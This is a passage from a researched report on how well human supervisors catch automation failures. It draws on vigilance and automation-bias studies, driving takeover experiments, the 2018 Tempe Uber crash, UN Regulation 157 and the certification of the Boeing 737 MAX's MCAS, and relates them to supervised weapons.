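People are also more likely to miss things that rarely appear. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had volunteers search cluttered pictures for a tool, a task somewhat like screening luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in 100 did. Wolfe and colleagues attribute this to people learning to give up the search sooner after a long run of pictures without a tool.

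Two years later, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff argued that many of these people had seen the tool but pressed the wrong key out of habit. They showed 20 young adults 1,400 pictures each and let half the participants correct their previous answer.

| Pictures with a tool | Missed, no correction possible | Missed, correction possible |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
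| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Letting people correct their answers removed most of the extra misses. With a supervised weapon, this helps only if the operator can still call off the shot. The test also covered only objects that people could recognise once they looked, so its result does not apply to a jet that appears on the screen as a missile.

It is less certain whether rarity affects experienced professionals as much. Fleck and Mitroff cite a large study in which rarity did not significantly affect how accurately readers of medical images detected disease, and they note that these readers spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray. But Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* gives a researcher's estimate that rarity may account for about half of the cancers that breast screening misses. A weapon supervisor with a few seconds per track works at a pace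 closer to that of airport screeners, who take three to five seconds per bag.

The effect seems to grow for the very rarest targets. *The ultra-rare-item effect*, by Mitroff and Biggs, analysed millions of searches. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players of a baggage-screening game spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A weapon fault that affects one engagement in 1,000 would belong to the second group, and because faults come in many types, each type is rarer than faults as a whole. Players of a game have less at stake than a weapon crew, so the 27% is not a forecast of how many faults a crew would notice.

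### Complacency and automation bias

A supervisor's experience with a machine affects how closely they watch it. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested this with 40 people in four 30-minute sessions of a PC flight simulation. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic monitor looked for system malfunctions, and they had to catch the ones it missed. The monitor's reliability stayed constant for some participants, either high or low, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others.

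After about 20 minutes, people with the consistent monitor caught substantially fewer of its failures than people with the changeable one. Parasuraman and colleagues called this complacency. People seem to check a machine less once they think they know what to expect from it. A good record cannot fully explain the effect, because some people in the consistent group had a monitor that was consistently poor.

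In the same experiment, participants who had no steering or fuel to attend to detected failures very efficiently, regardless of how the monitor's reliability varied. Complacency thus appears when a person has other things to do, as someone does when supervising a weapon while handling radio traffic and reports. Mackworth's volunteers also had only one task, but they still got worse at detecting the signal. The malfunctions may have been easier to see than a double step of a pointer, since people's detection of conspicuous signals declines less over time.

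Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's recommendations without checking them against other evidence. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, distinguishes two kinds of error. In an *error of omission*, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. In an *error of commission*, a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine. A supervisor who must intervene in a silent failure mainly risks errors of omission, while one who approves targets mainly risks errors of commission.

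Automation bias can survive strong contrary evidence. *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a 2026 Financial Times column in The Straits Times, mentions students who followed a robot away from the fire exits in a simulated emergency. Kahn and colleagues describe the British Post Office scandal, in which a faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local post offices. Officials found it easier to believe that hundreds of people were stealing than that the software was wrong. They had years to reconsider, which suggests that lack of time is not the only cause of the bias.

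Parasuraman and Manzey's review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) concludes that complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as beginners. Simple practice does not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. Adding a second person may not prevent it either, because the bias can also affect teams. The review traces both problems largely to how people direct their attention.

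### What a failure leaves the operator to work with

After noticing a failure, the operator must understand it. That depends on situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is present, what it means and what will happen next. In a 1995 experiment, Endsley and Kiris automated a navigation task with an expert system and then made the system fail. People who had left more of the decisions to the system had poorer situation awareness and took longer to decide what to do. The most likely reason was that they had followed the task passively instead of working through it themselves.

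A 2014 meta-analysis looked for the same pattern in 18 experiments that compared less automation with more. More automation was associated with better performance while the automation worked (a rank correlation of 0.51, on a scale from −1 to 1), but with worse performance after it had broken down completely and people had to do the task by hand (−0.34). Situation awareness also tended to be poorer with more automation (−0.29).

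The trade-off was sharper in the six experiments that compared automation that only gathers or analyses information with automation that also chooses the action. In those experiments, the correlations were 0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after it failed. A supervised weapon is the second type of automation because it selects its own targets. However, the −0.90 is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because at least two of the six experiments did not measure performance after a failure. The ranking also counted only whether a difference was statistically significant, not how large it was.

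Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, object that the findings may not apply to complex work. Only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students, and those four give little support to the general pattern. One of the four, with air traffic controllers, found no effect of the degree of automation on any measure. In Jamieson and Skraaning's own experiment with licensed nuclear plant operators in a full simulator, more automation had no effect on routine performance and improved situation awareness.

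This is a serious objection to applying the −0.34 to a missile crew, but it is not evidence that professionals cope well with failures. Of the experiments with non-students that Jamieson and Skraaning list, only the one with air traffic controllers reports how people performed after the automation failed.

The meta-analysis also provides little evidence about whether supervisors notice failures, because a failure is usually obvious when automation breaks down completely and a person has to take over by hand. Its results can help estimate how many seconds a supervisor needs to understand a failure and decide what to do, but they are hardly any use for estimating the chance that a supervisor will spot a misidentified aircraft.

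### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge had explained years earlier why better automation might leave people less able to deal with its failures. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, including emergencies, so the operator faces the hardest situations with the least practice.

Skills and knowledge fade without use, and knowledge develops only through use. An experienced plant operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots back and forth. An experienced operator who has spent years watching a machine do this may have become a beginner again. Bainbridge suspected that the first automated plants worked as well as they did because former manual operators were watching them, and the next generation would not have their skills.

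Operators who supervise a machine also lack an up-to-date picture of the process. Bainbridge reports that operators who controlled a plant by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone who must suddenly take over from a machine doesn't have that time and must act on minimal information. Making operators write down readings does not solve this, because they can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

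Her most awkward point for weapons is that a person cannot check in real time whether an automatic system is deciding correctly, because engineers install it to decide faster than a person and take more factors into account. At best, the operator can judge whether the results look acceptable. But if people's judgement was too poor for the task, it is unclear why anyone should rely on it to spot the machine's mistakes.

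The more reliable a system is, the less practice its supervisors get in handling failures, so the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training.

Not all of Bainbridge's argument applies equally to weapons. Much of it is about steering a process to safety, which takes more skill than stopping a gun, and she recommends automatic shutdown where that is simple and cheap. Her point about monitoring applies in full, because even if stopping the gun is easy, a person must first recognise that the target is wrong. The argument about judgement is also weaker when people and machines are good at different things. A Phalanx operator cannot calculate trajectories as fast as the gun, but may know that a helicopter is due back at the ship.

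Bainbridge argues that failures that unfold within a few seconds and without warning need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If no such response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge concludes that nobody should build the system.

### What reduces these effects

In the experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, people whose automation varied in reliability stayed more alert, which suggests that deliberate failures could help supervisors stay alert too. Such failures are better introduced in drills than in live operation. No navy would make a working gun fail to keep its crew alert, and Bainbridge warns against adding artificial computer failures because operators would stop trusting the system. Vigilance research offers some support for using drills. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, people who first train with frequent signals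 later detect more of them, even when signals become rare.

Long practice with one signal may also help. In an experiment by Fisk and Schneider, people who had practised a detection task over several hundred trials, until it became automatic, showed no decline in detection performance during a watch. Such practice seems promising for failures that always look the same, but it offers less for unforeseen ones. As Bainbridge observes, a simulator cannot reproduce a fault that nobody knows about.

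This optimism may be compatible with Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that training cannot prevent automation bias. A drill could make people check more often without removing the bias, and routine practice with a working machine may do nothing to prepare people for a failure. None of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis let participants experience an automation failure in training, so their results describe people who had not been prepared for one.

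Designers can also make failures easier to perceive. People detect a signal more reliably when they both see and hear it than when they do only one. Bainbridge wanted alarms for any unlikely event that an operator must notice quickly. She also saw that too many flashing lights confuse people, and that somebody still has to notice when the alarm system fails. The meta-analysis found no clear benefit from better displays, but it included so few experiments that it could easily have missed one. An alarm or display can draw attention to a misidentification that the system has not detected only if it uses information from an independent source.

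*The ironies of human factors* (2025), a response to Bainbridge, objects more broadly to treating people as the weak part of the system. It argues that her field tends to see variation in how people work as a problem to eliminate, although few of the field's own solutions would work without that variation. The objection has some force against laboratory studies, because an experimenter who plants a known fault and counts the misses will not record the times an operator makes sense of something no designer foresaw. Those times are a reason to keep people involved, but they provide no estimate of how likely people are to catch the next failure.

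### People overseeing AI

Newer AI systems give supervisors more to check. According to the Straits Times column, AI can vastly increase the number of potential targets on the battlefield, and AI agents do the same to the amount of office work that people must review. An eight-month study at an American technology company found that a surge in productivity came with mental fatigue, burnout and weaker decisions. Amazon has reportedly made senior engineers approve AI-assisted changes by less experienced colleagues. A more knowledgeable person then does the checking, but still has more of other people's work to read than before.

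In February 2026 two academics at the Wharton business school introduced the term "cognitive surrender" for people who give up their own reasoning and adopt the AI's judgement. This goes further than complacency, in which a supervisor looks too rarely, because someone who has surrendered their reasoning may look at every case and agree each time. A rule that requires the operator to review each engagement would help with complacency but might do nothing about cognitive surrender.

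Larwood and colleagues use a hypothetical AI that advises air traffic controllers on landing order to show how such habits could form. They based the example on a December 2023 incident in which a busy controller missed a chance to land an aircraft sooner after it had declared a fuel emergency. In the example, the AI's advice is sometimes too hard to understand in the time available. After this has happened repeatedly, controllers may ignore the advice or follow it without understanding it. This is an engineering analysis, not an experiment, so it does not show which habit is more common. One of the proposed remedies is to monitor operators for unusual patterns in how they accept recommendations. A commander could then see that a supervisor has approved the last 500 engagements without a pause, but this could happen either because the supervisor is inattentive or because the weapon is performing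 very well.

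## Driving studies: taking control from an automated car

The experiments on attention and automation show how often people miss a failure, but few measure how many seconds people need to respond to one. Most such measurements come from research on automated cars. Carmakers need them because the range of a car's sensors limits how early the car can warn its driver. The research is also fairly easy to carry out, since any licensed driver can take part and many universities own a driving simulator.

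SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation in numbered levels. A Level 2 car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to intervene at any moment. In a Level 3 car, the driver may read or watch a film, and the car alerts the driver to take over when it reaches its limits. A Level 2 driver therefore has to notice failures that trigger no warning, while a Level 3 driver mostly waits for an alert.

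### How a takeover experiment works

In a typical experiment, a volunteer sits in a driving simulator and does an assigned task, such as playing a game on a tablet, while the car drives itself along a motorway. After a while, the simulator sounds a tone and displays a request to take over, because two crashed cars are blocking the lane ahead. The researchers choose beforehand how many seconds away the obstacle is, often between three and seven. They call this interval the time budget, and it corresponds to the time available.

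The simulator records when the driver looks up, when their hands reach the wheel, and when they first steer or brake. Takeover time runs from the car's request to take over until the first steering or braking. If the car makes no request, timing starts when the hazard appears. Many laboratories count a two-degree turn of the wheel or a 10% press of the brake pedal as the first action.

Some researchers also measure the quality of the takeover, such as how hard the driver brakes or swerves and how close the car comes to the obstacle. A driver who swerves sharply after one second has a short takeover time but may hit a car in the next lane. Takeover time also excludes the seconds the car then needs to slow down or change lanes.

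### What 129 studies found

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies reported 520 average takeover times, one for each group and condition. The mean of these averages was 2.72 seconds, with a range of 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The slowest average came from an experiment in which the car counted down from 60 seconds, so the drivers had no need to hurry. In another experiment, drivers only had to brake when a bright red stop sign appeared, and they took 0.87 seconds on average.

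To separate the causes, Zhang and colleagues built a statistical model of all 520 averages. In the baseline case, a car at Level 3 or above uses a sound to request a takeover. The driver is looking at something else but holding nothing, the hazard is at most eight seconds away, and the driver doesn't have to account for other traffic. Each row below changes one of these conditions.

| Condition | Estimated mean takeover time |
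|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.15 seconds |
| Low urgency (15 seconds or more, or no foreseeable collision) | 3.43 seconds |
| Medium urgency (8 to 15 seconds) | 2.75 seconds |
| Driver holds a device | 2.71 seconds |
| Request makes no sound | 2.66 seconds |
| Driver must consider other traffic | 2.58 seconds |
| Driver has no visual task | 1.95 seconds |
| Request also vibrates | 1.80 seconds |
| Level 2 car | 1.62 seconds |

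Holding a device slows drivers so much partly because moving the arms back to the wheel can take longer than perceiving the request and thinking about it. Practice also has a large effect. Drivers responded about one second faster on their second takeover in an experiment than on their first. Age made no consistent difference, although older people react more slowly in simple tests.

Urgency has the largest effect in the table, probably because drivers don't respond as fast as they can when they have time to spare. They check the mirrors and adjust their seating position first. *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) reviewed 25 earlier studies and found the same pattern. Drivers took 1.14 seconds on average with a time budget of three seconds, and 3.04 seconds with a budget of seven. Takeover time therefore depends on both how fast drivers can respond and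 how urgent the situation seems.

Eriksson and Stanton then ran their own experiment with no emergency. According to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Over to You, Automation* (2017), 26 people aged 20 to 52 drove a simulated car at about 113 km/h (70 mph), with and without a distracting task. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control, and their times were longer and varied more with the distracting task. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) reports the researchers' advice that designers should consider the range of times, not only the average.

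The 25.7-second response shows that some drivers are very slow to take control on request when nothing looks dangerous. This driver might have been faster with a crashed car ahead, but a failure may not look dangerous at first.

Zhang and colleagues say that their averages cannot establish a safe time budget, because collisions depend on the slowest responses. Groups with a longer average takeover time also varied more (the correlation between mean and standard deviation was 0.82). The averages also leave out drivers who never responded. If 18 of 20 drivers take 2.5 seconds on average and the other two hit the obstacle without reacting, the reported average is still 2.5 seconds.

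Nearly all of this evidence concerns announced failures. Only 34 of the 520 averages come from conditions in which the car made no takeover request. In direct comparisons, drivers who received a request responded 0.58 seconds sooner on average. This figure also excludes people who did not respond, so it may understate the difference a request makes.

### Acting before understanding

Drivers can start to steer before they know what is around them. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, cite a simulator study by Gold and colleagues in which drivers looked up from their task after 0.5 seconds on average, had their hands on the wheel after 1.5 seconds, and looked at the mirrors after about three. Since the mean takeover time across all studies is 2.72 seconds, many drivers probably begin to steer or brake before they have checked whether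 the next lane is free.

This order makes sense. An alarm alerts drivers that they must do something, and one glance ahead may be enough to see an obstacle. Drivers have to look in several directions and remember what they saw to know where the other cars are, and they have to look for longer to judge how fast those cars are moving.

Drivers who have little time to take control respond worse, even if they respond quickly. Gold and colleagues found that drivers braked and steered more abruptly when they had five seconds before a collision than when they had seven. In another simulator study, few drivers with two seconds' warning got past a hazard safely, while drivers with five or eight seconds did considerably better. Samuel and colleagues tested whether drivers looked for a pedestrian who might step out from a hidden position. Drivers needed at least eight seconds' warning to match people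 who had been driving all along.

Drivers take longer still to regain control of the car. Two simulator studies suggest that they may need 20 or even 40 seconds before their steering is fully steady. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* suggests that this is because people's eyes guide their hands when they steer, and this link breaks down when the car steers itself. It describes an experiment by Navarro and colleagues in which drivers who took over from automatic steering to avoid an obstacle drove less stably than drivers who had steered all along.

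### How long it takes to understand a traffic scene

Lu and colleagues measured understanding separately from action. They recruited 34 people aged 20 to 31 at an engineering university, 29 of them men. Each person watched 24 animated clips of a three-lane motorway, seen from the driver's seat with three mirrors. The clips lasted 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds and showed four or six other cars.

After each clip, the participants reconstructed its last moment by placing cars on an overhead view of the road and marking each one as slower than their own car, faster, or equally fast. The researchers compared this reconstruction with the actual scene. They discarded the results of two people who had used their fingers as a memory aid.

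Half of the participants saw a long version of a scene and the other half saw a shorter version with the same final positions, so only the viewing time differed. This control matters because some scenes were much harder than others, especially those with distant cars.

| What participants had to reproduce | Viewing time after which accuracy levelled off |
|---|---|
| Which lane each car was in | 3 seconds |
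| Number of cars | 7 seconds |
| Overall layout of the cars | 7 seconds |
| Positions of the cars | 12 seconds |
| Relative speeds of the cars | Still improving at 20 seconds |

The speed result was also the most consistent, with the longer clip improving speed judgements in 23 of the 24 scenes. Lu and colleagues think that people must find the cars before they can follow them to judge their speed. Consistent with this, the eye tracker showed that participants divided their attention about equally between the road and the mirrors two to four seconds into a clip, and looked mostly at the road after seven seconds.

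"Levelled off" here means that further viewing brought no statistically significant gain. The 7 and 12 seconds are approximate, because an experiment with only 32 people could have missed a small improvement. The 20 seconds for speed may be an overestimate for many real situations, because the other cars' speeds differed from the participant's by at most 2.5 metres a second (9 km/h). A driver should need less time to recognise a car that is approaching much faster.

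In other respects the experiment was easy. The participants had no other task, were not tired, knew they would have to rebuild the scene, and did not have to drive. No car braked or changed lanes. Lu and colleagues therefore suspect real drivers may need longer. They also decline to recommend a general warning time, because the time needed depends so much on the traffic.

People were poor judges of their own understanding. Participants who felt they had too little time, or who found the task difficult, did not do significantly worse than the others. That an operator feels ready to take over is therefore weak evidence that they understand the situation.

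However, a driver may not need to know the whole scene to choose the right action. In a similar study in 2020, Lu, Happee and de Winter added clips with a stationary car in the lane ahead and asked participants whether they would brake, swerve or do nothing. How accurately participants rebuilt the scene had little to do with how well they chose. Someone who sees an obstacle can brake without knowing how many cars are behind. Knowing the whole scene matters more when the safest response depends on something other than the obstacle.

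### What simulators may get wrong

Only five of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis used a real car. Drivers may respond less urgently in a simulator because they are in no real danger, but other features of the experiments make them look faster than they would be on the road. In 92 of the studies, the same people took part in several conditions, so by the second takeover they knew what to expect. Drivers who could anticipate a takeover request responded about half a second sooner, whereas a driver on the road may go months without one.

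These errors work in opposite directions, and nobody can tell from the simulator data alone which is larger. In the model by Zhang and colleagues, takeover times did not differ significantly between simple and elaborate simulators. This is only mildly reassuring, because drivers in an elaborate simulator also know they are safe. Zhang and colleagues think simulators may correctly show which conditions slow drivers down even if the measured times are wrong. The finding that a handheld device delays a driver is therefore more trustworthy than the figure of 2.72 seconds.

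The meta-analysis also has gaps on fatigue and alcohol. It could not estimate the effect of drowsiness or of how long the car had been driving itself, because many studies did not record them. A driver who has fallen asleep may take far longer to take control than anyone in the data.

### Drivers who watched and still crashed

On a test track, researchers can use real cars and still choose the moment of failure. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues ran three test-track experiments with 106 drivers (*Automation Expectation Mismatch*, 2018). The car drove itself very reliably for 30 minutes while the driver supervised. Then the car in front pulled out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag that the driver had to avoid.

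Of the 76 drivers with a reported result, 21 (28%) hit the object while looking at it. These crashes happened even though reminders to supervise had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, and the researchers had explained the system's limits and the driver's responsibility. With so few drivers, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 39%.

Victor and colleagues attribute the crashes to a mismatch in expectations, since the drivers saw the object but did not understand that they had to act. The only sign of the failure was that the car did not brake. A driver who trusts the car will probably wait for it to brake, and little time remains once it has clearly failed to do so. Unlike people who miss a signal in the vigilance experiments, these drivers saw the object but did not recognise the failure.

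*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and Dozza, 2021) examined how 76 drivers responded in the same kind of test. The drivers who crashed reacted later at every step, from the first look of surprise to steering and braking, and some never put their hands on the wheel. Only drivers who had reported high trust in the automation crashed. Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel made no difference to how they responded.

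*Automation Expectation Mismatch* is entirely the work of Volvo Cars researchers, and the company had little to gain from finding that its customers supervise automation poorly. The paper concludes that carmakers should either design automation that does not rely on the driver or make it unmistakable that the driver is still driving. The 28% applies to a single unexpected failure after half an hour of faultless driving, and drivers who had already experienced such a failure would probably do better.

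Silent failures can also be too subtle to notice immediately. In the simulator experiment in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, drivers held the wheel loosely while the car steered through bends, and pressed a paddle to take over if something went wrong. They responded more slowly when the steering error was mild, or when they also had to count sounds. A mild error takes longer to carry the car out of its lane, but drivers lose some of that extra time because they take longer to notice the error.

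### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that the ride-hailing company Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and intervene. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash from the car's data and a camera facing the operator in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

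| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Drives at about 71 km/h | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and labels her a vehicle | Looks down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and predicts no collision | Looks down |
| 1.5 | Plans to steer around an unknown object | Looks down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second | Looks down |
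| About 1.0 | Continues to suppress braking | Looks up at the road |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow down gradually | Looks at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Starts to steer |
| 0.7 after impact | Off | Brakes |

The software had no rule for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. Each time it changed the woman's label, it discarded the record of her movement, so it treated her as a new object that was standing still or travelling along the next lane. The system reported no fault during the trip.

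Uber's engineers built in the one-second pause because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The pause gave the system time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when it began. After the pause, the system would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision, not if it could only make the impact less severe.

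The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond. The road had street lighting and nothing blocked the view. Two to four seconds is close to the average takeover time in simulators, where an alarm usually prompts drivers to act. The board's conclusion that an attentive operator would "likely" have had enough time is reasonable but not certain.

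The operator's phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip, and she spent about a third of the driving time looking down. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. She had completed the same route 73 times in automated mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times.

About 19 minutes before the crash, the system alerted the same operator that it was switching itself off, and she took manual control three seconds later. That is an ordinary response time to an alarm in the simulator studies. It did not indicate how she would respond to a failure that came without an alert.

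The operator broke Uber's rule against using a phone. Uber caught 18 operators breaking this rule between April 2017 and February 2018, and it checked the camera recordings only occasionally. In autumn 2017 the company also reduced the crew of each car from two people to one.

The operator was the last safeguard, because Uber had switched off the Volvo's built-in collision warning and emergency braking while Uber's own system was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its systems active and 20 variations in how the pedestrian walked. The car avoided her in 17 of them without any action by a driver, and in the other three it slowed to less than 16 km/h before impact. The simulation assumed perfectly working sensors, so it probably overstates somewhat how well Volvo's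 systems would have performed, but they might still have prevented the crash.

### The UN rule for automated lane keeping

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* sets the conditions under which carmakers can sell automated lane keeping, and it covers drivers who do not respond. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* describes automated lane keeping as a system that drives the car on motorway-type roads for extended periods. The regulation took effect in January 2021, and United Nations records list 57 parties to it. It first allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), an amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h and added provisions for changing lanes.

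When the system reaches its limits, it must ask the driver to take over, and it must keep driving in the meantime. If the driver does not respond, the car begins a "minimal risk manoeuvre", in which it switches on its hazard lights and brakes to a standstill. It normally may not begin this until ten seconds after the request, to give the driver time to respond, but after a severe failure it may begin at once. The car should normally brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared, which is firm but well short of an emergency stop.

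If automated driving will have to end at a known point, such as the end of a motorway, the system must issue its takeover request early enough for the car to stop before that point. At 130 km/h the car covers about 361 metres in ten seconds and needs another 163 metres to brake at the permitted rate. The request must therefore come at least 524 metres ahead, about 19 seconds before the car would come to rest. At 60 km/h, about 200 metres is enough.

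Ten seconds is well above the average takeover time and, going by the results of Lu and colleagues, about long enough for a driver to learn where the surrounding cars are. It is too short for the slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment, who needed 25.7 seconds. Under the regulation, the car would stop for such a driver rather than crash, so the ten seconds can be a convenience and need not be long enough for everyone.

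The regulation also requires the system itself to brake or swerve when a collision is imminent. The car must check that the driver is in the seat, belted and responsive. These rules work because a car can reach a safe or nearly safe state by stopping. A car stopped in a motorway lane can still cause a collision, but it is usually much less dangerous than a moving car that nobody controls.

All of this depends on the system recognising that it has reached its limits. In Tempe, the system did not recognise an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact. A car that confidently misidentifies an obstacle will not issue a request or start a minimal risk manoeuvre, so the ten-second period never begins. Regulators can address this only by requiring proof beforehand that the system rarely makes such mistakes.

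In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, which set common safety requirements and a shared method for validating the systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The United Nations (2026) received the draft regulation, provisionally number 185, on 28 July and then sent it to member countries. They have six months to object, so it cannot take effect before 2027. If a car has no driver on board to take over, the system has to reach a safe state by itself.

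## Aviation evidence: pilots and unexpected automation failures

Most people in the driving experiments were ordinary motorists with little practice at supervising a machine. Airline pilots have flown with autopilots for decades, rehearse failures in simulators, and work in pairs. Aviation regulators also state how many seconds of pilot delay the machine must tolerate, while the US directive on autonomous weapons gives no such figure for operators.

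### Reaction times in the certification rules

Before an airliner can carry passengers, its manufacturer must show that a pilot can recover from an autopilot failure. A test pilot flies the aircraft or a simulator while engineers introduce a fault, such as a "hardover", in which the autopilot suddenly drives a control to its limit. The test pilot must then wait before correcting the fault, to imitate an ordinary pilot's slower response.

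The waiting times come from *AC 25.1329-1C* (2014), an advisory circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration. It divides the pilot's response into recognition and reaction. Recognition lasts from the failure until a pilot could be expected to realise that they must act. A manufacturer must justify assuming a recognition time of less than one second for a hardover. Reaction lasts from the end of recognition until the pilot begins to recover the aircraft.

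| Phase of flight | Assumed reaction time after recognition |
|---|---|
| Climb, cruise, descent and holding | 3 seconds |
| Turns and other manoeuvres | 1 second |
| Approach | 1 second |
| Final phase of landing, for example below 80 feet (24 metres) | None |

The FAA assumes pilots react faster near the ground because it expects them to watch the aircraft more closely there. That is plausible, but it also means the pilot has to react fastest when the aircraft has the least height to lose.

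These figures are not comparable with the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds in driving research, which is usually measured from an alarm. The three seconds start only after the pilot has recognised the failure. In a "slowover", in which the autopilot drifts gradually off course, recognition may take much longer than the reaction. The FAA warns that a sideways drift in cruise may go unrecognised for a significant time unless the aircraft has an alarm for steep banking.

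In *Automatic Pilot System Approval* (1968), the FAA explained that past certification programmes had accepted the three-second delay. It cited no experiment, but called the delay reasonable because operating procedures required at least one pilot to monitor the autopilot at all times.

The JATR (2019), a panel of US and foreign aviation authorities that reviewed the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, looked for studies to support the FAA's pilot response times and found none. It doubted that crews still watch autopilots as closely as they did in 1968, now that autopilots rarely fail. It also objected that test pilots know which fault is coming and what to do about it, while pilots on routine flights expect no fault.

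The panel's most important criticism is that manufacturers treated a test procedure as a prediction of how pilots would respond. The delay was meant to make the test harder for the aircraft. Manufacturers added one second for recognition to three for reaction, and seem to have assumed when designing aircraft that a pilot will respond correctly within four seconds of any such malfunction.

TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on airliners, also depends on pilots responding quickly. When another aircraft comes too close, TCAS displays and announces a command to climb or descend. Its designers assume that the pilot starts to comply within five seconds of the first command, and within 2.5 seconds of any later command that strengthens or reverses it. This is easier than handling an autopilot failure, because the pilot does not have to diagnose the problem.

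The limited evidence on malfunctions suggests that pilots take longer to respond than the FAA assumes. The JATR cites several FAA studies in which general aviation pilots, who mostly fly small aircraft, took many seconds and sometimes many minutes to recognise and respond to a malfunction. These include Beringer and Harris's work on autopilot malfunctions, published as an FAA report in 1997 and in a journal in 1999. Airline pilots have more training, but the JATR also cites a NASA study in which active airline pilots took substantially longer than the FAA's figures, even when they expected the event.

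### How the 737 MAX software failed

The Boeing 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with larger engines than its predecessor. At high angles of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air), the engines and their housings tended to push the nose up. Boeing compensated with software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor indicated too high an angle while the pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

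Pilots could stop or reverse this movement at any time with the electric trim switches on the control wheel. But if the sensor still reported too high an angle, MCAS moved the stabilizer again five seconds later.

Each aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one per flight, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). One bad sensor could therefore make the software push the nose down repeatedly during a normal climb. A Boeing engineer had asked in December 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor.

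MCAS did what Boeing had programmed it to do and reported no fault, so in the terms used for weapons this was a silent failure. The false reading also set off the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn that the wing is about to lose lift, and made the captain's airspeed and altitude readings disagree with the first officer's. None of these warnings pointed to MCAS. The JATR found that a decision during certification had removed MCAS from the draft operating manual, so the pilots could not have looked it up.

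### What Boeing assumed, and what its own test showed

Manufacturers classify possible failures by severity as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. The class determines how unlikely the failure must be and what safeguards the design needs. Boeing classed unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major" because it expected pilots to readily recognise the movement, act at once to relieve the force on the control column, and follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabilizer.

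Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* cites the belief that pilots could react within four seconds as one reason for this rating. MCAS moved the stabilizer by 0.27 degrees a second, or about 1.1 degrees in four seconds, which a pilot should have been able to overcome. In a little over nine seconds, the stabilizer would move 2.5 degrees, the most it could move in a single activation.

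An assumption about how fast people react led to a rating that was too low to require a second sensor.

Boeing tested the assumption in an engineering simulator. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), engineers made the stabilizer move as MCAS would and observed how pilots responded. They did not simulate the faulty sensor that might cause the movement, so the pilots did not experience the stick shaker or the conflicting readings.

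In November 2012 a Boeing engineer reported on simulator sessions in which the stabilizer ran away during a tightening turn. One pilot, helped by good teamwork, recognised the problem and reacted in about four seconds. The other took more than ten seconds to reach the cutout switches, which disconnect the electric trim motor, and judged the result "catastrophic". The engineer asked colleagues whether they should raise the severity rating, on the assumption that some pilots would not recognise the failure quickly enough.

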